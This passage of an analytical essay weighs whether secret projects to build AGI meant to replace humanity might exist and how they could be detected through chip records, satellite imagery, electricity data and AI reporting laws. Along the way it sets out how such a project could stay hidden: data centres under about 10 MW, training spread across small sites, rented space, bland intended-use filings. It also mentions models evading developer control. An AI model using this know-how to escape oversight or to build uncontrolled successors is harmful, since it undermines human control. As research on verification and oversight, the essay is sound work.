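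A project also needs staff, and if its founder tells recruits the real aim, more people can reveal it. If he hides the aim, he needs researchers who will leave out human control without asking why, and they may steer the work back towards an ordinary product. Recruiting only people already known to share the aim would be easier, but then the staff list would be a clue to it.

Builders currently have little legal reason to hide. No statute seems to forbid building an AI in the hope that it will replace humanity, although laws against planned violence would apply to anyone who meant to kill people with it. A ban would give builders a reason to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how governments could enforce a future international halt to such research. Scher expects that some people who defied the halt might leave public clues by publishing their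 findings for ideological reasons or organising events. If some believers would be that open while breaking the law, they should be at least as open while their work is legal. But Scher says only that some rule-breakers might do this, and he treats covert projects as a separate and harder problem.

Amodei said that if he thought handing government to AI was a good idea, he would advocate it in public, as he has done with other unpopular views. The blogger thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds this consistent with everything Amodei has said publicly, and that long record is some evidence that he is telling the truth. His denial of holding that view adds almost nothing by itself, since someone hiding it would probably say the same.

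On this evidence, a builder would be more likely to hide the project's aim than its existence. The aim attracts the stigma, and a company can easily leave it out of a mission statement. But many successionists have posts, talks or friendships that would give outsiders a clue to it. The chance that a builder's aim would become apparent seems close to even. An estimate of 90% seems too high given the guests who would not give their names, and 10% seems too low given how many believers give interviews.

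### Why a separate project may be unnecessary

A successionist may never need a dedicated project. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are already trying to build AGI with far more money than a group of successionists could raise. Someone who wants AGI to exist and does not much mind what happens to humans afterwards can apply to work at one of these companies.

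How well ordinary AI development serves a successionist, someone who wants AI to replace humanity, depends on how hard it is to control AGI. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that today's methods would produce a superintelligence with goals nobody chose, an ordinary laboratory will build a successor to humanity by mistake. A successionist who agrees with them only has to help it arrive sooner. He could openly do useful research, invest in the company or lobby against regulation, and hide only his motive. His colleagues would see nothing odd, because they want the same next model for different reasons.

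Speeding up ordinary development is close to what e/acc openly recommends. Verdon advises developing advanced AI as fast as possible, which people can do at an ordinary laboratory. The researcher who told Samuel that he was okay with human extinction already worked for a major AI company. If he acts on that opinion, the most obvious way is to keep doing his job.

The belief that AI should replace humanity may be a product of working on AI. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit argues that people who work on a technology they think could be disastrous feel uncomfortable because they also want to see themselves as good. Most resolve this discomfort by deciding that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to get there first. Less commonly, they adopt successionism and decide that being replaced by AI would not be a disaster. Kulveit does not test this explanation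 of how the idea spreads. If he is right, many successionists were already building AI and adopted the view because it let them continue, which makes them unlikely to leave and found a secret laboratory.

The absence of known dedicated projects is therefore weak evidence about how many people hold the view. Suppose either 100 or 1,000 skilled people hold it, both numbers are equally likely initially, and outsiders would detect half of all dedicated projects. If each believer has one chance in 10,000 of starting a project, the chance of detecting none is 99.5% with 100 believers and 95.1% with 1,000. Detecting none then lowers the probability of the larger number only from 50% to 49%. If each believer instead had one chance in 100, it would lower that probability from 50% to about 1%. These figures are invented, but the contrast does not depend on them. Detecting no projects is strong evidence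 against a large number of believers only if believers tend to set up on their own, and the ordinary laboratories give them a good reason not to.

People who want AI to replace humanity have less reason to take on the cost and risk of a separate organisation if they can pursue that aim from a well-paid job at an ordinary laboratory. The existence of ordinary laboratories therefore makes a dedicated project less likely, but it also makes the absence of one less reassuring, because people with that aim could be working in those laboratories instead.

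Working inside an AI company is a limited strategy for successionists. Most AI companies try to align their models with human values, which successionists consider a mistake, and Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. A lone employee who wanted the opposite would have to get past colleagues who test for misalignment. If ordinary engineering can keep AGI under control, his work would go into producing an obedient machine, and he would have a reason to leave and start his own project.

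### A worthy successor or any successor

Successionists differ over whether it matters what the successor is like. Faggella would hand the future only to an intelligence that deserves it. Verdon's movement asks for less. According to its newsletter, the future is good as long as consciousness flourishes, whether or not it is human. The British philosopher Nick Land asks for almost nothing, and in his version human values place no limits on the machine. Science and Culture's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), drawing on an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, explains that Land sees capitalism as a process driving towards artificial superintelligence and human extinction, and that he welcomes both.

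People who share Land's indifference have little use for a dedicated project, because any AI that ordinary laboratories lose control of would satisfy them, and the sooner the better. People who insist on a worthy successor are harder to satisfy. An AI that escaped from a careless company might be cruel or feel nothing, and they would consider either a catastrophe. They would also be dissatisfied with an AI that obeyed its owners. To get what they want, someone would have to work out what makes a mind worthy and then build one, which no frontier laboratory claims to be doing.

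The people with the most reason to start a dedicated project are those who care most about the successor's character, and they may also be the easiest to find. Faggella wants as many people as possible to discuss what would make a successor worthy, and anyone who thought they had an answer would want others to check it before acting on it. They would also have reason to delay, because a mistake could permanently put the wrong mind in charge. Those who care least about the outcome are harder to find, but they have less reason to build anything of their own.

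### From belief to action

Very few people act on their most extreme opinions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom coins the term "apocalyptic residual" for those who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He argues that human motives vary so much that somebody in a large enough population will take almost any action open to them. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, a tiny fraction of humanity would be enough to destroy civilisation.

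*Who Would Destroy the World?* (Torres, 2018) describes the kinds of people who might want to do so, including believers in a purifying apocalypse, radical environmentalists, people who think that ending all life is the only way to end suffering, and individuals with a private hatred of everyone. Few of them have had the skill, money and companions to do much to achieve their aims. The exception usually cited is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

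Successionists differ from this group in ways that could make them either more or less likely to act. They are often well educated, well paid and experienced in AI. They can also think of themselves as benefactors, so they do not have to overcome the ordinary horror of mass killing. Torres writes in Truthdig that most pessimists and environmentalists who want humanity to end insist that this be voluntary, whereas successionism is compatible with machines taking over by force. But most of the successionists quoted here describe something they would accept or not resist, and someone who is "okay with" an outcome usually leaves it to others to bring about.

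Bostrom's argument also depends on large numbers. One person in ten million is about 800 people worldwide, which is more than enough if one person can act alone. But an AGI project needs a founder with unusual abilities and a staff who will follow. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. If there are 20,000 and 1% are committed successionists, those 200 people could staff a small company if they all found each other and agreed to join. Symposia help them meet, but also draw journalists' attention to the guests.

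The prior probability that a dedicated project exists has to be estimated from something other than the absence of known projects, or that absence would be counted twice. One starting point is the number of AGI projects of any kind, and Fitzgerald and colleagues counted 72 active ones in 2020. A rough expected number of dedicated projects is that count multiplied by the share of founders who are successionists and by the chance that such a founder would make succession the project's purpose. Both multipliers are guesses. The share might be between 1% and 5%, since Lanier and Teslo think that believers are few and the unsourced 10% includes people who would merely accept extinction. The chance might be between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, because a successionist founder can also run an ordinary laboratory and wait.

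| | Founders who are successionists | Chance that such a founder makes it the purpose | Probability of at least one dedicated project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Middle | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| High | 5% | 10% | 30% |

The calculation treats the founders as independent and relies on a six-year-old count of projects that omitted many deep-learning groups. With twice as many projects, the low and middle figures would roughly double and the high one would rise to about 50%. Lanier's remark that believers cluster in influential positions is a reason to assume they make up a larger share of founders than of researchers. But believers may be less likely to build something separate because they can easily work inside an ordinary laboratory.

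A prior between about 1% and 30% is therefore defensible, and about 5% is a sensible starting point. These figures cover AGI projects of every size, most of which had only a few staff and no realistic prospect of building AGI. The prior for a dedicated project with the means to succeed must be lower.

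## What such a project would cost, and who can afford one

Whether a dedicated project could succeed depends heavily on money, and money also limits what the silence can reveal about people's motives.

Suppose that nobody who wants to build unaligned AGI can pay for it. Then no serious project, meaning one with a realistic chance of success, will exist for the public to hear about, whether or not anyone wants to build one. The absence of known serious projects is certain in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it is no evidence about whether anyone wants to build unaligned AGI.

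| | Means within reach | Means out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has the will | A serious project may exist. If it does, silence has probability 1 − d | No serious project, so silence is certain |
| Nobody has the will | No serious project, so silence is certain | No serious project, so silence is certain |

Only the top left cell can produce anything but silence. Silence is therefore evidence that nobody has the will only to the extent that people with the will would also have the means. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that somebody has the will, that anyone with both will and means starts a project, and that d is 0.9. If people with the will have a 60% chance of having the means, silence lowers the probability that somebody has the will from 50% to 32%. If they have only a 2% chance, silence lowers it to 49.5%.

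People without much money can still attract attention, as the creator of ChaosGPT did. But the absence of serious projects is equally likely whether there are no successionists or many poor ones.

### What the leading companies spend

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). An estimated $5.93 billion or more of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has computing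 capacity equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips.

These sums pay for much more than one model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the cost of the most expensive training run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of the run for GPT-4 in 2023.

Before the final training run of a model, a company runs experiments at various scales, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on final runs. They found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. MiniMax spent $141 million in a year, about 23% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, about 12%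 of it on final runs. A project that budgeted only for the final run would need four to ten times as much money if it experimented as much as these companies do.

Staff are expensive too. In a 2024 study of frontier models, Epoch AI found that research staff made up 29–49% of development costs and hardware 47–67%. Scher notes that experienced people are also scarce.

Costs on this scale exclude individuals, cults, university groups, ordinary start-ups and nearly all of the 72 projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues counted in 2020. The five laboratories with the most computing power in late 2025 (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) could pay, as could a few other technology companies, some rich states and perhaps a handful of billionaires. Companies like MiniMax and Z.ai, which spend a few hundred million dollars a year or less, can follow some way behind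 the leaders.

This gives a rough prior for serious projects. Suppose 20 organisations could afford to work at or near the frontier. If 2% of their leaders are successionists and 3% of those would make succession their project's purpose, as in the middle estimate for projects of all sizes, the chance of at least one serious dedicated project is about 1%. The low and high guesses give 0.2% and 10%. Successionists may be more common among these leaders than in these estimates. If the accounts of Larry Page's argument at the 2015 party are right, at least one person who could pay for such a project has successionist sympathies. But large organisations have boards, investors and thousands of employees, who make it harder for a leader to redirect the work towards replacing humanity.

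### Models that anyone can download

A poorer group can start with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and retrain. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. They measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of several benchmarks, and it averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

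The true lag may be longer. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two.

Companies that follow the leaders also seem to train their models for much less. The Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the index, and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs). That is less than a tenth of the 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

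Denain and Wu convert such figures into money with a simple formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

These estimates assume a chip that can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, costs $2 an hour and runs at 25% utilisation (the share of its peak speed that a training run achieves in practice). The price and utilisation are both within the ranges that Denain and Wu consider for ordinary training. On these assumptions, the final training run cost about $13 million for Kimi K2.5 and about $150 million for GPT-5. If Moonshot, which developed Kimi K2.5, divided its spending as OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai did, experiments would bring its computing bill to between $60 million and $135 million. That is cheap for an AI company but far more than a small group of enthusiasts could afford.

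### Why estimates of falling costs differ

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute that a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of 60. Ho and colleagues estimated a factor of 3 in 2024. Their main estimate in a 2025 study was 6, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a range of 16 to 60.

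MIRI picks a level on an index of AI capabilities, finds the models that each reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measures how fast the compute fell. Across levels, the median is a 16-fold drop per year, and an average weighted toward the levels the researcher trusted most is about 60-fold.

These figures are higher partly because they measure how fast followers catch up. A follower knows that the capability is possible, may have heard how the leader achieved it, and can train on the output of the leader's model, a technique called distillation. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities while using 3% of the compute. Lower estimates are usually meant to measure how quickly methods improve at the frontier, where nobody has a better model to copy.

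The studies also cover different years and kinds of training. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study used models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. MIRI used models from 2023 to 2025 and included gains from post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

MIRI's estimates are also very noisy, with compute needs falling by about 2× a year at one capability level and about 30,000× at another. In the comments on the full version, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a critic took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result, but withdrew this after a recalculation without them left the median at 16× a year and lowered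 the average only from 57× to 44×.

The critic's other objections are harder to answer. Developers may have trained newer models to do well on benchmarks, and many newer models do more computation while answering, which a count of training compute leaves out. But the two sides' estimates ended up fairly close. The MIRI researcher's overall estimate is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. The critic's forecast for the following year implied a factor of about 13.

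*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates near the bottom of the range, between about 3-fold and 4-fold a year, including a guess by Dario Amodei. Epoch AI's essay gives an estimate of about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

Some improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, which further complicates the estimates. In one comparison, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of that scale. If the pattern holds, some of the measured progress comes from large companies scaling up existing methods, and a group that can afford only small runs would miss much of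 that gain.

### Cheap ideas and expensive tests

A small group might still discover methods of its own. Scher reports a 2025 finding by Barnett that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work on fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP. On the same assumptions as for Kimi K2.5, that much computing costs a little over $2,000, so a lack of money would hardly stop anyone from running experiments of this size.

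But Barnett looked at ideas that had already succeeded in large models, and their inventors could not have known beforehand which ideas would succeed. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Scher makes the same point and notes that researchers need much more compute to find out which ideas are promising. Other ideas look useless until models are large enough. For example, training GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time.

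A small group could therefore produce good ideas without being able to tell which were good. It could wait for large companies to do the testing and then copy what worked, but that would keep it behind them. If followers save money this way, they should have more of their budget left for final runs, and Denain and Wu looked for signs of this. MiniMax fits the prediction, and Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Z.ai does not clearly fit it, and three companies are too few to support a conclusion.

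### How long before $5 million is enough

Suppose that a capability costs $500 million today and a small group has $5 million. The cost has to fall by a factor of 100 before the group can afford it. If the cost falls by a factor of f each year, it will be $500 million / f^t after t years. This equals $5 million when f^t = 100, so:

t = ln(100) / ln(f)

The first AGI could cost far more than $500 million. The last column of the table shows how long the group would have to wait if the starting cost were $50 billion. The cost would then have to fall 10,000-fold, which would double each wait.

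| Yearly fall in cost | Years from $500 million to $5 million | Years from $50 billion to $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The formula applies only to a capability that somebody can already build, so the waiting time for AGI starts only when somebody has built one. Today's best model may not be AGI, and nobody knows what the first AGI will cost. The rates of 16 and 60 are especially unsuitable before the first AGI exists, because they describe followers catching up with capabilities that others have already reached. Epoch AI explains that distillation makes an existing capability cheaper but does not extend what the best models can do.

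To build AGI first, a small group would need to discover something that much richer laboratories had missed. Scher thinks poorly funded researchers defying a ban would make progress slowly or through a new approach to AI, if at all. Nobody can rule out such a discovery or predict one by extrapolating from past training runs.

The formula also leaves out progress at the frontier. By the time the group could afford today's best model, the leading companies would have much better ones. That gap could matter a great deal if the group wanted its AGI to replace humanity, because the AGI might face more capable systems that people still controlled. It would not matter if the group only wanted to reach a fixed level of ability.

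The estimate also leaves out most of the group's expenses. If experiments and staff took 90% of the $5 million, only $500,000 would remain for the final run, and the group would have to wait for costs to fall another tenfold. That would lengthen every wait by 2.1 years if costs fall threefold a year, or by about 7 months if they fall 60-fold. Cheaper chips or a richer backer would shorten the wait. The group would also have to pay to run its AGI, but this may not remain an obstacle for long. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes an Epoch estimate that the price of using a model of fixed ability falls about 13-fold a year.

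Despite these omissions, it is clear that more people can afford to act on an unusual motive as costs fall. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, make a similar point about AI treaties, and note that satellites may miss data centres that draw less than about 10 megawatts. The absence of known projects in years when perhaps 20 organisations could afford one is therefore weaker evidence about a later period when thousands can.

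### Retraining an existing model

Anyone who wants a harmful AI today can retrain an open-weight model towards harmful aims. Retraining adjusts a finished model with comparatively little extra data, so it costs a tiny fraction of the original training. It doesn't make the model much more capable, though, so a retrained Kimi K2.5 could do harm only with roughly the abilities it already has. Making it substantially more capable would require paying for further research and training.

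People who retrain such a model are therefore not building AGI, even if they want humanity gone. Counting them would give some evidence of how common the will to build unaligned AGI is, but little evidence of whether anyone has the means.

This will change if a company publishes the weights of an AGI. Anyone who wanted to could then retrain it cheaply and would need only enough computing power to run it. If open-weight models were still four months behind, this could happen about four months after the first AGI, sooner than any of the waiting times in the table. But that lag reflects what companies have chosen to release so far. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, but Epoch AI's data lists its newer Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an online service. Companies may withhold an AGI's weights for commercial reasons or because they fear misuse, and governments may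 forbid them to publish the weights. A small group would then have to wait until it could afford to train its own AGI.

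## What chip records, satellites and reporting laws can reveal

A serious attempt at AGI needs many chips, and the chips need buildings, electricity and cooling. Outsiders can look for all of these without the developers' help. Their chance of finding a project depends mostly on its size.

### Counting chips

Outsiders can count AI chips fairly well as they are manufactured because so few companies make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

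With more work, researchers could probably trace much of this remainder, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. If the missing chips were as powerful as H100s, a million of them would equal more than half of OpenAI's estimated capacity. But the limit is very loose, because one owner would have to hold all of them, and they are much more likely to be scattered among ordinary companies that nobody has listed.

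Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. By November 2025, Epoch AI had located facilities holding only about 15% of the chips. It was looking for large sites it could confirm from public sources, so the figure does not show how much a determined search could find.

Smuggling is a good test of chip records because smugglers try to keep their chips out of them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, roughly as much as xAI had at the time.

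The researchers estimated the total in two ways. They added up the chips that indictments and press reports describe as having left legal channels, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. They also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each might sell, which gave a median of about 700,000.

Publicly alleged cases involve nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though prosecutors have not yet proved most of these cases in court. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Another alleged case involved an order of 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, for a Chinese electrical appliance maker. The order was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff.

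Estimates of how much chip smuggling is detected are largely guesswork. Epoch AI assumes a median detection rate of 25% and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It based the median partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are about 25% and 33%. If these rates are a fair guide, people can hide a large purchase of chips more than half the time.

However, a dedicated project might not need to hide its purchases. American rules require exporters to trace a chip's final users down the supply chain, although C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds gaps in enforcement. These rules exist to keep chips away from certain countries and buyers, and a company that buys chips for use inside the United States is not exporting them. The think tank CNAS (2025) has proposed that companies also notify the government of chip exports and changes of ownership. This would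 make the records more complete, but a dedicated project would still look like any other customer in them.

### Finding the buildings

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands beside the building or on its roof. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI uses this to study data centres. Its researchers gather building permits, local legal documents and satellite images, and count the cooling units. They estimate the site's power from the type of cooling and the number and size of the fans, then use the power to estimate its computing capacity. The real cooling capacity can be twice or half what their model gives. They estimated from such evidence that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, partly housed in weatherproof tents, was using 691 megawatts (MW).

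FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that satellite images are a useful independent check on permits and company statements, which can be incomplete or wrong. But someone has to know where to look before the images can help. Epoch AI finds many candidate sites through news, rumours and existing databases, and says it may never hear of some obscure ones. It expects to miss many data centres below 100 MW.

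Recognising a data centre in a picture is possible at smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because smaller sites look more like other buildings:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | Data centres worldwide with at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 |
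| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | About 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A 10 MW data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual enough to attract attention. A 1 MW site has no such feature, and photographs taken from aircraft, though sharper, show the same unremarkable exterior.

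The evidence for the 10 MW limit is weak. It comes from a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the four was a small university cluster.

Four misses are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. A program that finds a fraction r of small data centres would miss four in a row with probability (1 − r)^4. This is still 5% when r is 0.53, so the test is just about compatible with a program that finds half of them. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so reliable detection might begin well below 10 MW.

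A perfect score on large data centres does not measure how often the program mistakes other buildings for data centres, which matters in a wide search. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a rate invented for illustration, investigators in a country with five million commercial buildings would have 5,000 false alarms to check. That is several times the estimated number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide.

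Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit relies on a single open study. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have capabilities that public researchers lack. The limit could also be too low, since it assumes that nobody is trying to hide. They conclude that if somebody is, nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

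Running at 25% of their peak speed, as in the earlier cost estimates, 10,000 H100-equivalents could repeat the estimated final training run of Kimi K2.5 in about four weeks and that of GPT-5 in about ten months. They could not keep up with the leading companies. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents would need about 1,700 MW at the same ratio of chips to power, so a project on that scale could not escape notice by being small.

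### Reading the electricity meter

Electricity use is a second way to find a data centre. Most commercial buildings use more power by day than by night, whereas a data centre often draws a high, steady load around the clock. A utility would notice a steady 10 MW customer, but smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. At 1 MW, large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses also look similar, and at 0.1 MW a data centre's load is no longer distinctive.

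Electricity records work best together with satellite imagery, because a building that looks ordinary may use an unusual amount of power. Investigators need the utility's cooperation to get these records, though, while anyone can buy satellite images. EU energy rules require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use to the authorities every year. This threshold is a twentieth of the power at which satellite detection becomes reliable, but the reports are about efficiency and do not describe the AI models that a site trains.

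### Confident estimates that depend on a treaty

Other researchers are much more confident that governments could find hidden computing power. In *AI 2040*, a scenario AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, the two governments could track down about 98.5% of existing AI chips.

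Governments would first take joint control of new chips, with inspectors checking that the few companies and factories making them supplied only licensed customers. Next they would look for chips already in use. Most of these are in data centres so large that they use the output of entire power plants, and governments would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. They would then move all the chips they had found to licensed sites, where each country could send auditors to check what the other was doing.

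The 98.5% is a model's output, and nobody has tested it. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a post about further research, a reader quotes a related estimate from the scenario's supplement on covert projects. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This differs from the share of chips that governments could trace, since American officials might strongly suspect a violation without having unambiguous evidence. AI Futures Project says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

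The estimate is also closer to Koopmanschap and Barten's than it looks. If governments failed to trace 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips, about 300,000 would be missing, and a hidden cluster of 100,000 could easily be among them. The scenario's forecasters are reassured mainly because they think such a small share would be of little use. They calculate that a state that hid 1.5% of its computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

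A secret project might avoid large buildings by training one model across many small sites connected through the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines this possibility under a treaty MIRI has proposed, which would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. A network of smaller unregistered clusters would also be illegal, but inspectors who found one cluster would have trouble proving that it belonged to a network.

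A MIRI researcher used results from published experiments to build a simulator that estimates how well a network of separate clusters could train a model. MIRI then added a limit on each cluster's memory to the proposed treaty. It estimates that the limit would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. The operators would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one to install and repair equipment.

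MIRI concludes that such an operation would be very unlikely to stay secret. Governments would have tracked down most chips when the treaty began, inspectors could visit any suspicious site, and the treaty would reward and protect technicians who reported the operation. This conclusion is plausible for a network of that size, but the simulator extends published results to scales nobody has tried, so its estimates of the number of sites and the cost could be wrong.

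Both estimates rely on an inspection regime that does not exist, so neither describes current conditions. No international inspectors count the chips leaving TSMC's factories, no treaty requires anyone to register 16 chips, and governments have no general right to search Nvidia's customer records for unexplained buyers. A technician who services a small AI cluster today has nothing illegal to report. Both studies are also about a government or a well-funded organisation breaking a ban, whereas a dedicated project can now buy its chips openly.

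The methods are unfinished. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is so narrow, but they say the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of checks, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff. They rank satellite images and public information below all six, as less robust supplements, but these are most of what outsiders have for now.

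### What developers have to report

Some governments require AI developers to report on their largest models. The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold of the three main laws. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP in training a general-purpose model, or of learning that it will. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Both state laws place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

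These thresholds are high enough that, by Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5's training compute fell below the European one and GPT-5's fell below the American one. As methods improve, developers will be able to train more capable models while staying below any fixed threshold.

The revenue condition is a bigger gap for finding dedicated projects, because people who want to replace humanity may not be selling anything. In California, a developer with revenue below the threshold still has to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A project that earned nothing and released nothing would have little to file until it had such an incident. The AI Act covers models that companies put on the European market, so a project with no plans to offer its model there could fall outside it.

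None of the three laws makes cloud providers report what their customers train. The United States came closer to requiring this in October 2023, when President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster that fast has about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the order applied whether or not the cluster's owner sold anything. The Commerce Department also drafted a rule that would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

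The reporting laws cover a model's intended uses but don't require founders to say what they hope will eventually become of humanity. Under the AI Act, a developer's technical documentation must list the tasks the model is intended to perform. California requires developers to report a new model's intended uses. A successionist company could answer "research and programming" to both, and the answer might be true of the model in question.

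California's law could cause such a company more trouble because it requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. A large company that wanted its model to evade control would have to describe safeguards it did not believe in, and the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who knew the truth would have a specific offence to report, and the law protects some employees who report such dangers. Officials who had only the published document would probably not notice the deception.

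### What the computing is for

Epoch AI warns, in a passage quoted by 404 Media, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may leave researchers "in the dark about who uses it". OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the parties sometimes keep the details secret. A project aiming at unaligned AGI could likewise rent space in a well-known data centre that researchers have attributed to someone else.

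Telling what the chips are doing is even harder. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's work from outside measurements such as power consumption, at least when the operator is trying to mislead inspectors. Inspectors who succeeded would learn only that the chips were training a model. Two laboratories could train identical models for opposite reasons, using the same hardware and the same amount of electricity.

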